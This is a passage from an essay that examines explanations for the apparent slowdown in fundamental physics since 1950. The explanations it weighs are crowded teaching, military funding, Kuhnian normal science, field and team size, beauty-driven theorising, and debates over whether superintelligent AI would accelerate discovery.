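Organisation also changed within physics. The historian David Kaiser has studied how American universities coped with the rush of students after the Second World War, when physics enrolments grew faster than those of any other field. Before the war, courses on quantum mechanics often covered what the theory means, for example whether a particle has a definite position before anyone measures it. Kaiser compared lecture notes, examinations and textbooks, and found that teachers with large classes dropped such discussions in favour of calculations, which were easier to teach and mark in bulk. When enrolments collapsed in the early 1970s, discussion questions returned to the textbooks. This suggests that crowded classrooms, and not only intellectual fashion, drove the change.

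The neglect of these questions probably delayed at least one important result. In 1935 Einstein and two colleagues argued that quantum mechanics must be incomplete, because it implies strange connections between distant particles. John Bell, a particle physicist at CERN, took up the problem in 1964 while on leave. He proved that if particles carry definite properties and cannot influence one another faster than light, then measurements on separated pairs can be correlated only up to a limit. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations above that limit. Bell's proof needed only simple mathematics, but few physicists noticed it for years. John Clauser and Stuart Freedman carried out the first test in 1972, and their results agreed with quantum mechanics. Clauser struggled to get a permanent academic post, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2022.

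The history of Bell's theorem is good evidence that a scientific culture can keep able people away from a question they could answer. It is weaker evidence about the discovery of new laws, because the experiments confirmed quantum mechanics, which physicists already had. The timing also makes it hard to blame calculation for the later stagnation, since physicists built the Standard Model during the enrolment boom, and some of its decisive steps, such as the proof that the strong force weakens at short distances, required difficult calculations. Steven Weinberg, whom Strevens quotes, knew of nobody active in the advance of post-war physics whose research had benefited significantly from the work of philosophers. The change in teaching could still have done harm later, when students taught this way were running departments and calculation alone was no longer producing new laws.

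Paul Forman, another historian, argued in a 1987 article that military money drew American physicists towards devices and techniques and away from understanding nature, while they thought they were choosing their own problems. Around 1950, nearly all federal funding for academic physics in the United States came from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. One of Forman's main examples was the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, which Charles Townes and his students built in 1954 with military support.

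Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that Forman took for granted a true path from which physics had strayed. Kevles argued that physics is what physicists do, and the same agencies also paid for particle accelerators that had no obvious military use. In 2006 Joan Bromberg added that people who worked on lasers moved between devices and basic questions about light. In the early 1980s Alain Aspect used lasers to test Bell's theorem much more convincingly than before, so a device helped to answer the kind of question that Forman thought physicists had neglected.

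Forman was probably right that military funding influenced which problems physicists studied, but that influence does not explain why fundamental discoveries became rare. The Standard Model dates from the years of generous military funding, and the slowdown came after military support for basic research had begun to shrink. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from supporting research without a direct military purpose, although the Atomic Energy Commission continued to pay for accelerators.

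### Kuhn's normal science

In Thomas Kuhn's theory, a science can have a long quiet period without anything having gone wrong. He argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", in which they accept a framework, or paradigm, and solve puzzles within it, such as measuring a constant more accurately or applying a known law to a new case. If a puzzle remains unsolved, they usually doubt the people working on it before they doubt the framework. They lose confidence in the framework only when serious anomalies persist, and then they consider rival frameworks and may adopt one.

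The orbits of Uranus and Mercury illustrate why this is sensible. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. He later explained Mercury's odd orbit in the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it did not exist, and general relativity eventually explained the orbit. Nobody could have known beforehand that the method would work for Uranus but not for Mercury. Physicists face a similar choice today with the effects attributed to dark matter, which could come from something unseen, as with Neptune, or could mean that the law of gravity is wrong.

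More than two hundred years passed between Newton's *Principia* of 1687 and special relativity, so by Kuhn's standard a quiet half-century is not unusual. Adding physicists would not necessarily shorten it, because in normal science they would solve more puzzles within the existing framework without trying to overthrow it. The theory's weakness is that it puts no limit on how long normal science lasts, so it fits almost any history. It also does not make clear whether physics should be in crisis now. Physicists know that the Standard Model is incomplete, but its main gaps, such as gravity and dark matter, lie outside what the model describes and rarely interfere with the calculations it is used for.

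Max Planck suspected that new theories win mainly because their opponents die. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) cites a test of this by the economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues, who studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, former collaborators published less in those fields and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Since the state of the field did not cause the deaths, this is fairly strong evidence that leading scientists can hold newcomers back, at least in biology and medicine.

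### Large fields and large teams

A field's growth may itself make it harder for new ideas to gain attention. Johan Chu and James Evans argued this in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), using 90 million papers from 241 subjects and 1.8 billion citations among them. They compared how citations were distributed when a field was small and when it was large. When researchers in electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent received 8.6 percent of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 percent, and the share of the least-cited half had dropped from about 44 percent to just over 20 percent. The most-cited papers also tended to stay the same from year to year.

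Sobkowicz calls the process behind this "ossification". Nobody can read everything in a large field, so researchers rely on works that everyone knows, and a new idea may never get enough attention to spread. If this is correct, hiring more scientists could slow a field down, however clever they are. But citations measure attention, and researchers may keep citing an old paper because nobody has improved on it. Fields also tend to grow as they mature, so the effects of size and age are hard to separate. The theory fits the foundations of physics less well than engineering, because theorists working on fundamental laws publish only perhaps ten thousand papers a year.

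Evans also worked with Lingfei Wu and Dashun Wang on the size of teams. In 2019 they published an analysis of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used the disruption index, which measures whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it built on. Let i be the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, j the number that cite both it and its references, and k the number that cite only its references. The index is

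D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 30 cite only its references, the disruption score D is 0.5. If instead 10 cite only the new paper and 60 cite both, D is −0.5, because most authors treat the paper as an addition to earlier work. As team size rose from one to fifty, disruption fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. The same people did less disruptive work when they joined larger teams, so the pattern does not arise simply because the most original people prefer to work alone.

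The index gives higher scores to papers that later authors cite without also citing earlier work, as two physics papers in the study show. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published a theory of how systems such as sandpiles organise themselves into a state where a tiny disturbance can set off an avalanche. Their paper scored 0.86, in the top 1 percent. In 1995 Wolfgang Ketterle's group reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum object. That paper scored −0.58, near the bottom, although Ketterle won a Nobel Prize for the work. Satyendra Nath Bose and Einstein had laid the theoretical groundwork in the 1920s, and later authors cite their work too. Large teams in physics often exist to test old predictions with expensive apparatus, so they would score badly however well they were organised.

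*Innovation by Displacement* uses the same index to support a broader claim about breakthroughs. Li and his colleagues distinguish papers that combine ideas from distant fields from papers that replace an existing idea with a better one for the same job. Scientists they interviewed associated breakthroughs mainly with replacement. Across 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024, those that scored high on unusual combinations tended to score low on disruption. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, for example, had seven references, all standard works for a young logician, but it laid the foundation for the modern computer.

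One study concludes that progress slows because most research extends dominant ideas rather than overturning them. This accurately describes particle theory since 1973, but it may not be the cause of the slowdown. Physicists have not replaced the Standard Model partly because it keeps passing their tests. The same study finds that new methods displace old work more often than new theories do, which supports the view that instruments determine how fast physics advances.

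Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, looked for papers that open new areas of research. They mapped science by linking two concepts once a paper had used both. A paper opens a gap if its new link closes a loop of concepts that have no links across the middle. For example, in 1994 Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a problem about finding routes through a network. His paper closed a loop of five concepts, and others later filled the space inside it. Such papers make up 0.84 percent of all papers and come disproportionately from small, less established teams. They receive fewer citations than comparable papers in their first five years, but more over twenty years.

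The share of gap-opening papers has fallen since about 1930, at least partly because the map fills up as more people publish. When Kedrick and her colleagues shuffled the concepts at random among the papers, the share rose and fell at the same times. The decline therefore does not by itself show that science has become worse organised.

The delay in recognition matters because researchers need grants long before twenty years have passed. Sobkowicz describes a field experiment in which evaluators gave the most novel research proposals lower scores. In his own simulation of grant competitions, funding shifts towards mediocre work unless reviewers are unusually tolerant of proposals unlike their own. In a satirical story from 1948, the physicist Leo Szilard presented such reviews as a way to slow science down. Most of the direct evidence here also comes from outside physics, but young theorists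 depend on established ones' judgement for both jobs and grants.

### Theories chosen for beauty

Sabine Hossenfelder has made the best-known case that physicists' own habits are to blame for the lack of progress in the foundations of physics. She begins by arguing that experiments are expensive, so physicists run few of them and make fewer accidental discoveries. Without those discoveries, they do not get the new technology that would make experiments cheaper. In a comment on Woit's *Why the foundations of physics have not progressed for 40 years*, a blog post about her argument, the physicist Alessandro Strumia argued similarly that colliders still depend on electrons and electromagnetism because physicists have found almost no practical use for the heavier particles they discovered, not even in building better colliders.

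Hossenfelder says theorists have had few surprises from experiments and have relied on beauty instead. Her main example is "naturalness". The Higgs boson is about 10^17 times lighter than the Planck mass, the scale at which quantum effects of gravity should become strong. If very heavy particles exist, their effects should push the Higgs mass up towards their own, unless those effects cancel out to many decimal places. Many theorists found such a precise cancellation implausible as a coincidence. They preferred supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a partner. The partners make the cancellation automatic, provided they are not much heavier than the Higgs boson. The Large Hadron Collider should then have been able to produce some of them.

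The Large Hadron Collider has not found any supersymmetric particles. Hossenfelder (2019), in *What does the future hold for particle physics?*, contrasts the case for them with the case for the Higgs boson. Without the Higgs, the Standard Model gave probabilities greater than one at energies the collider could reach, so physicists knew that something new had to appear. Supersymmetry resolved no such contradiction. She argues that an unexplained small number is ugly, but that the laws of nature need not be beautiful. Without naturalness, the assumption that such numbers need an explanation, there was no good reason to expect anything else at those energies.

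She is right that the two predictions had very different foundations. But naturalness was more than a matter of taste. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used similar reasoning about the size of quantum effects to estimate the mass of the charm quark shortly before its discovery. Dark matter was another reason for optimism, since particles within the collider's mass range could have survived from the early universe in about the right quantity. Theorists had reasonable grounds to look for supersymmetry in 2008, but the confidence some of them expressed is harder to justify, as is their reluctance to give up the idea after years of negative results.

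Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of string theory, worries most about that reluctance. Students spend years mastering supersymmetry or string theory, and those techniques determine which problems they can work on. He noted that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still offered a graduate course on supersymmetric theories well after the collider's negative results.

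When Hossenfelder complained about baseless speculation, the mathematician Peter Shor replied that speculation had worked wonderfully from 1900 to 1975. Planck's packets of energy and Dirac's sea of electrons had little to support them at first. Shor thinks that experiments used to eliminate the bad guesses, but that a "complicated social process" now does this job badly. This is close to what Strevens's theory would predict when evidence runs short. According to a review of his book in Physics World, Strevens nevertheless opposes relaxing the iron rule for string theory, however elegant it may be.

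Defenders of the field also deny that everyone followed the same fashion. String theory dominated the leading American departments, but physicists elsewhere spent decades on other approaches, and these have not succeeded either.

| Alternative | Main idea | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technicolor | A new strong force does the job of the Higgs field | The Higgs boson's discovery ruled out the simplest versions |
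| Non-commutative geometry | Space has an extra structure that fixes the particles and forces | It predicted a Higgs mass of about 170 billion electron volts, but the measured value is 125 |
| E8 theory | One large symmetry contains all particles and gravity | Mathematicians showed that it cannot reproduce the known particles |
| Loop quantum gravity | Space itself comes in tiny units | No experiment has confirmed it |

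Warren Siegel, a string theorist, commented on Woit's post that people would move on if there were anything else to move to. Woit agreed that they would follow a good alternative if they could identify one, but said that theorists should be able to recognise a failed idea even without a replacement. Hossenfelder answered that alternatives exist but very few people work on them. String theory has indeed had far more researchers than any of its rivals, so the comparison is uneven. But the failures in the table make it unlikely that string theory's popularity is the main obstacle. Technicolor and non-commutative geometry made testable predictions, and both had trouble matching the data. Experimenters have hardly been able to test theories of quantum gravity, including string theory, in this way.

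Hossenfelder's favourite among the regimes that physicists have barely tested is the quantum behaviour of many-particle systems, which researchers can study in an ordinary laboratory.

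## The view that better minds would still speed up science

Costly apparatus, harder problems and badly organised research could each have slowed physics even if physicists were as able as ever. People who expect a great deal from superintelligence accept much of the evidence for this, but they say it doesn't test what far greater intelligence would do. Although the world has added a great many physicists since 1950, none has been as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond an average student, so nobody has seen how much such a mind would speed up physics.

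### Adding people and adding ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky largely agrees with the sceptics about the history. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he wrote that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, and gave this as a major reason why the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

Yudkowsky considered three explanations. Problems may get harder as fast as fields hire people. Discoveries may depend so heavily on earlier ones that extra people have little to do until the next one arrives. Or people may work badly together, because old scientists cling to old ideas, bureaucracies discard good work, and a group seems to have room for only one to five "heroes" before everyone else stops attempting anything important. He prefers the third explanation, though he says the sociology of science is not his field. The choice matters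 for his own position because, if either of the first two is right, the same obstacle would slow a large number of AI systems working side by side.

His case against the first explanation is weak. He could not see how fields that take whatever money they can get would end up hiring at just the rate that keeps progress steady. But in the economists' equation nobody has to arrange this, because knowledge settles into a constant rate of growth whenever research effort grows at a constant rate.

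Yudkowsky used a chess game as evidence that people's minds combine badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a single game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people. About five thousand of them voted on a typical move, with four young stars and a master to advise them. Kasparov won after four months, although the team played far better than its strongest member could have alone. Yudkowsky later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example because the team couldn't see his reasoning. Most of the voters were also too weak to contribute much. Yudkowsky replies that AI systems could have copied the best player's skill to all the others, whereas people have to train every expert from the beginning.

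Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known comparison is between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but no number of chimpanzees would produce a theory of gravity. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, he argued that anyone who claims greater intelligence brings little extra power should explain why that claim does not apply to the step from chimpanzees to people. He also argues from evolution that, because the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, our ancestors' brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient if extra thinking had soon stopped being useful, but they grew.

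Yudkowsky himself raises the main objection. Humans can talk, and later they could write, so their knowledge builds up over generations. If most of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from gaining this ability to share knowledge, a still cleverer species could not repeat the gain. He replies that we may have only 1 percent of the full ability, since people cannot copy skills directly from one brain to another. Yet he admits that the first 1 percent could matter more than the other 99. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore shows that numbers cannot always replace ability, but we cannot use it to estimate how much faster physics would advance with abler physicists, because chimpanzees do no physics.

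Chollet argued that if intelligence were so powerful, the people with the highest IQs would already have solved the world's great problems. Yudkowsky answered that all humans occupy "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds. We share the same design, and even John von Neumann, whom many colleagues thought the cleverest man alive, had a brain of roughly ordinary size. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, passed every human player within three days, so human performance is a poor guide to what is possible. But Go has fixed, known rules, and a program can play itself millions of times, while physicists are still trying to find the rules.

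### Faster, more numerous and better minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three ways a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer. The growth of the physics profession resembles collective superintelligence, but the sceptics treat it as a test of all three.

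Suppose a theory takes ten steps, each step takes a year of thought, and no step can begin until the previous one is finished. A hundred physicists would need ten years, the same as one physicist, because there is only enough work for one of them at a time. A single physicist who thinks a hundred times faster would finish in about five weeks.

Real research is seldom so rigid. If a step is a search for a lucky idea, a hundred people looking in different places will probably find it sooner than one. If the chance of success is the same on every day of searching, and they share each success immediately, they progress exactly as fast as one person who works a hundred times faster. Experiments, however, take the same time for everybody.

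| What each of the ten steps requires | One physicist | A hundred physicists | One who thinks 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of thought | 10 years | 10 years | 5 weeks |
| Half a year of study, then a search lasting half a year on average | 10 years | 5 years | 5 weeks |
| A search lasting a year on average | 10 years | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| A year of thought, then a month-long experiment | 10 years 10 months | 10 years 10 months | 11 months |

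Bostrom's third kind of mind does not fit into the table. It might find a route with three steps instead of ten, or take a step that no ordinary physicist could take. If even one of the ten steps requires such a mind, neither a hundred ordinary physicists nor a single very fast one will ever finish.

The Standard Model developed partly as a chain, with later theoretical steps relying on earlier ones. The main steps, from the equations of Yang and Mills to the 1973 result on the strong force, took 19 years. At a hundred times the speed, they would have taken about ten weeks. But the 1973 result also drew on experiments at Stanford's accelerator in the late 1960s, in which the parts of a proton behaved almost as if nothing bound them together. Faster thinkers would still have had to wait for the accelerator.

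Yudkowsky thinks that computers have an enormous advantage in work whose steps must happen in order. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, at one sentence every five seconds, they would have spoken about 10^12 sentences. An ordinary processor from 2013 carries out about 10^14 operations in sequence in a day, although each is far simpler than a sentence.

Yudkowsky nevertheless made an exception for the kind of physics the sceptics cite. If a laboratory closes overnight so that its researchers can sleep, its progress must be limited mainly by their time. Physicists would never leave a collider idle for that reason, because access to the machine is what limits their work. He saw no obvious way for faster human thinking to speed up high-energy physics, though he allowed that cleverer physicists might get more from existing data or ask better questions.

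Yudkowsky's guesses about research on AI itself are bolder. If researchers thought a thousand times faster, he expected progress to be perhaps fifty times faster, because their computers would not speed up with them. He also guessed that computers a thousand times faster would speed up the same research by a factor of five at most. By Amdahl's law, the first guess implies that thinking takes up about 98 percent of the time, and the second implies that computing takes up 80 percent if the factor is exactly five. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so they cannot both be right for one fixed programme of work. They can both be right if researchers adapt, and Yudkowsky expects faster thinkers to run smaller experiments. Particle physicists have less room to adapt, since a small collider cannot reach the energies of a large one.

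### Could a better mind manage with less data?

Waiting for experiments would matter less if physicists learned more from each one. Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* illustrates this. Its people have an average IQ of 140 by our standards, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to change in brightness, one every second. They stop after almost seven weeks, having spelled out a picture that seems to come from outside the universe. After years of study, researchers have two main theories, one of which treats the picture as a view of objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and by the fifth the researchers know almost exactly what to expect.

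Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, as a serious hypothesis though perhaps not the leading one. His companion essay *Einstein's Speed* makes the more modest claim that Einstein got ahead of his colleagues by drawing on the general character of the known laws, without waiting for new measurements to guide him.

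If the webcam takes thirty frames a second and the first shows the moment of release, the apple has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third. Three positions are enough to calculate one value for the acceleration, but not to check whether it is constant. For such a fall near the Earth's surface, Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by roughly one part in a billion, which over 2.2 centimetres is less than the width of an atom. The frames therefore give no reason to prefer general relativity to Newton's law, which is much shorter to write down. A mind that listed every fairly simple theory would include general relativity, along with a huge number of wrong theories.

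Data also plays a larger role in the story than in its moral. Both theories remain possible until the second picture arrives, and its first 128 changes fit only one of them. Ten years of thought by a planet full of geniuses had shortened the list of theories, but choosing between these two took a new observation. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias added that the decoders did not start from nothing, because experience of a rich world had already formed their minds.

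Yudkowsky is right that the theoretical limit on learning from data is very generous. A bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Picking one theory out of N equally likely ones therefore takes at least log₂ N bits. String theory has roughly 10^500 possible solutions, a number that Dubach, in *The Physics Department That Slowed Down*, holds against it. The minimum for choosing among them is

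log₂(10^500) = 500 × 3.32 = 1,660 bits

or about two hundred characters of ordinary text. The Large Hadron Collider has recorded incomparably more. But a bit counts only if its value depends on which theory is true, and almost all of the collider's data would look the same under any of them.

Infinitely many theories fit the data physicists already have. Any theory that reduces to the Standard Model and general relativity under the conditions they have tested will fit nearly all of it. For example, a theorist can add a particle too heavy for the collider to produce. According to Wolchover, its mass could be anything up to a million billion times what the collider can reach. Each mass gives a different theory, and for most of them no existing measurement could detect the difference.

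Defenders can answer that theorists have not used all of their data. Nobody can explain the twenty or so numbers in the Standard Model that physicists have to measure. Suppose they know each to three digits, which makes about sixty digits in all. A wrong theory with nothing to adjust would match every digit by luck about once in 10^60 attempts, so a simple theory that matched them all would persuade almost everybody without a new experiment. Niels Bohr did something similar on a small scale in 1913, when his model of the atom explained the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off, for which Johann Balmer had found a formula in 1885.

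This works only if the right theory is simple enough to determine the numbers. If the candidates are the 10^500 solutions of string theory and their predictions are spread evenly, matching all sixty digits would still leave about 10^440 of them. Mikhail Shifman, a particle physicist, asked Wolchover in 2012 how anyone could guess something about nature without guidance from experiment. Wolchover has since come to think that physicists may already have every clue they will ever get. If so, a better mind might be the only hope, but the clues might be too few even for that mind.

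### Small advantages that add up

Even if each gain in ability brings a smaller gain in results than the one before, the total can still be large. Gwern Branwen, who writes about statistics and AI under a pseudonym, defends this view in *Complexity no Bar to AI* against an argument from computer science. The argument's premises, as he lays them out, are that most important problems become explosively harder as they grow, that the best mind can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, that solving them brings only slightly greater rewards, and that slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run. He thinks each premise is doubtful or false.

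The first premise usually concerns perfect answers in the worst case. A standard example is finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. The number of possible tours grows very quickly with the number of cities, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest. Approximations are also enough for physicists most of the time.

Gwern illustrates how a small advantage accumulates with a match between Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, and Komodo, the best program of 2016. Their ratings imply an expected score of 94 percent per game for Komodo, which gives it a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. The calculation ignores draws, which are common at that level, but the advantage does grow with the length of the match.

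The same thing happens in research when several steps must all succeed. Someone who gets each of ten steps right 80 percent of the time completes all ten 11 percent of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). At 90 percent per step, the chance is 35 percent, so a modest improvement in reliability roughly triples the output.

Some of Gwern's other examples are less relevant to physics. A horse that wins by a fraction of a second takes the whole prize, and a shipping company that plans its routes 1 percent better may ruin its competitors. Physicists compete for jobs and credit in this way. But a physicist who is 1 percent faster than her rivals makes a discovery only 1 percent sooner than they would have, and the sceptics are asking how soon discoveries are made, whoever makes them.

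Gwern also finds diminishing returns among animals. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but does not seem eleven times as clever, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron presumably added less intelligence than the one before, yet humans still remade the planet. This is a fair reply to the claim that diminishing returns rule out large effects. But like the chimpanzee comparison, it does not separate the effect of bigger brains from that of language.

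### Amodei's middle position

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" the way economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one extra worker or field. He wants to identify where intelligence would help, where it would not, and what runs short once it is plentiful. He lists five limiting factors, each with an obvious counterpart in physics.

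| Amodei's limiting factor | An example from physics |
|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | The Large Hadron Collider took more than ten years to build |
| The need for data | No measurement yet chooses between the candidates for dark matter |
| Intrinsic complexity | Turbulent air is chaotic, so errors in a long forecast grow rapidly |
| Constraints from humans | The US Congress cancelled the supercollider in Texas |
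| The laws of physics | No signal can travel faster than light |

Amodei himself uses particle physics to illustrate the need for data. He considers its theorists already very ingenious and doubts that superintelligent ones would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. But in biology he expects AI to achieve fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten years. He also thinks intelligence will gradually find ways around most of these limits, for example by designing faster experiments, though never around the laws of physics.

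The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion by calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Using an equation like the economists', they estimate that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over a decade to bring a century of technological progress in that time. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

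That margin is comfortable only if the trends in computing and software behind it continue, and the tenfold allowance for experiments is a guess. MacAskill and Moorhouse also average progress across fields, so they say the world could make a century of progress in a decade even if particle physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced fast enough. Yudkowsky, Amodei, and MacAskill and Moorhouse all expect smaller gains in the field that sceptics use as their main example. They disagree with the sceptics mostly about whether other sciences are like it.

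### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating pace until they are many times more intelligent than people. He says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he thinks its defenders have not justified the growth rates they assume. He accepts the economists' finding that discoveries get harder to make, and he thinks machines would face the same difficulty because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". Like Chollet, he also expects bottlenecks.

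He also finds a mistake in Bostrom's case for explosive growth. Bostrom suggested that roughly constant effort had doubled computers' capacity every 18 months, which would mean that improvements were getting easier. But Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips show that the effort was not constant.

Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker. He notes that the ratings of chess and Go programs have risen only linearly while their computing power has grown exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies the expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Whether progress looks slow or fast therefore depends on the measure.

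Thorstad invited defenders to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially for a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In March 2025 they reported that this length was doubling about every seven months, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has since found a faster pace. This meets the request for a measure, but it cannot show how long the growth will last, which is what Thorstad doubts most.

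His argument is compatible with better minds speeding up science without any explosion. He grants that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. That might be far enough to reach a theory of dark matter.

### Kaplan's forecast

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated when AI might surpass human theoretical physicists. He was a physicist until 2019 and studied under Nima Arkani-Hamed, one of the field's leading theorists. The announcement of his CERN talk, *Human Level AI by 2030?* (Kaplan, 2024), called it plausible that AI would be better than people at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade. In January 2026 he told Wolchover there was about a 50 percent chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists in two or three years. By then, he said, it would be writing papers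 as good as those of Arkani-Hamed or Edward Witten, with little human help.

Kaplan gives this forecast even odds, and his company sells AI. Cari Cesarotti, a theorist at CERN, doubts it. She sees chatbots make mistakes and thinks they are making students worse at physics. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard University is closer to Kaplan. According to Physics World's report on his talk at a 2026 physics meeting, he considers a role for AI in physics inevitable.

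4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), a physics blog post, grants Kaplan's claim about the technology but disputes that theorists would quickly be replaced. Universities hire people who can win grants, and an AI system cannot apply for one. Some subfields would welcome machine-written papers and others would ban them, so replacement would be slow and uneven even if the papers were excellent. The post also doubts that AI would soon deliver an obviously successful theory of fundamental physics. Engineers need quantum mechanics to build transistors, but a theory deeper than the Standard Model matters mainly at very high energies, so for a long time nobody would need it to build anything.

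Even if Kaplan's forecast came true in full, machines that wrote papers like Witten's might not discover any laws of nature that experiments confirm. In 1981 Witten proposed supersymmetry as the explanation for the Higgs boson's small mass, a brilliant and influential idea that the Large Hadron Collider has failed to confirm. If one of the ablest theorists alive could not tell from the available evidence whether nature worked this way, a machine that wrote equally good papers might not be able to either.

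### What this view predicts

If ability is what limits discovery, much abler minds should make the largest difference in fields where the work is nearly all thinking. In mathematics, they should solve problems that generations of capable people have failed to solve, without new instruments or university reforms. The view that organisation matters most gives no reason to expect this from machines working in the same scientific institutions. The economists' equation allows for it, but only as a jump in researchers' productivity, which the equation does not predict.

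Ability should also matter more than numbers. Doubling the copies of an AI system should help only a little on problems whose steps depend on one another, while a more capable system should solve some problems that no number of copies could.

In the foundations of physics, this view differs most clearly from the apparatus view over what a theorist could do with existing data. If this view is right, a sufficiently able theorist, human or machine, should be able to explain some of the Standard Model's unexplained numbers, or work out what dark matter is, before anybody builds a larger collider or a more sensitive detector. On the apparatus view, the same theorist would produce better and better candidate explanations but have no way to choose between them.

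## Whether physics slowed down at all

All the explanations so far depend on the claim that physics has slowed since 1950. That claim is hard to test because nobody has a unit for measuring discoveries. Researchers have tried asking physicists for their opinions, studying which work wins prizes and counting citations.

### What physicists think of past discoveries

In 2018 the software entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist and computer scientist Michael Nielsen asked 93 physicists from leading universities to compare Nobel-winning discoveries in their field. The physicists saw two discoveries at a time and chose the one that had contributed more to scientific understanding. One pair might be the neutron and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. The physicists judged 1,370 pairs, or about 15 each. Collison and Nielsen published the results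 in The Atlantic, and Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* reproduces much of the article.

Collison and Nielsen assigned each discovery to the decade when it was made, not the decade when it won the prize. According to New Things Under the Sun, a decade's score was the chance that a physicist would prefer a random discovery from that decade to a random one from another decade.

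The first decade of the twentieth century scored poorly, partly because the Nobel committee was still working out what the prize was for. One early award went to a better way of lighting lighthouses and buoys. Scores were highest from the 1910s to the 1930s. Paul Dirac, quoted in UnHerd, said that in this period "even second-rate physicists could make first-rate discoveries". Scores then declined, apart from a partial recovery in the 1960s, which Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science* calls a good decade for particle physics. Chemists and medical researchers, who compared prizes in their own fields, instead rated the second half of the century above the first, with no clear trend within the second half.

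The survey stops at the end of the 1980s. Collison and Nielsen said that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won the physics prize, too few to judge, and they took the low number as a further bad sign. But their count looks wrong. By 2018 the committee had honoured work on an ultracold gas (1995), evidence that neutrinos have mass (1998), the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998), graphene (2004) and the detection of gravitational waves (2015). Even if gravitational waves are credited to the earlier decades when physicists designed the detectors, four discoveries remain. Later prizes went to the 1995 discovery of a planet orbiting a sun-like star and to evidence gathered since the 1990s for a giant black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The survey therefore omits many of the discoveries that a defender of modern physics would mention first.

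Another problem is that discoveries become more famous as they age. Physicists learn about the discoveries of the 1920s as students, from textbooks that treat them as the foundation of the rest of physics. When a writer for Physics World picked the most significant prizes since 2000, one criterion was whether people had already heard of the winners. Age should have favoured old discoveries in chemistry and medicine too, but it did not. Fame can explain the whole decline only if physicists revere their founders more than other scientists do, which is possible.

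The wording of the question may matter more. "Contribution to scientific understanding" favours basic laws over materials and devices, which won many of the later prizes. A physicist who ranks the neutron above giant magnetoresistance, the 1988 discovery that led to hard disks that hold far more data, may simply care more about what matter is made of. If so, part of the decline reflects how many prizes went to fundamental physics in each decade.

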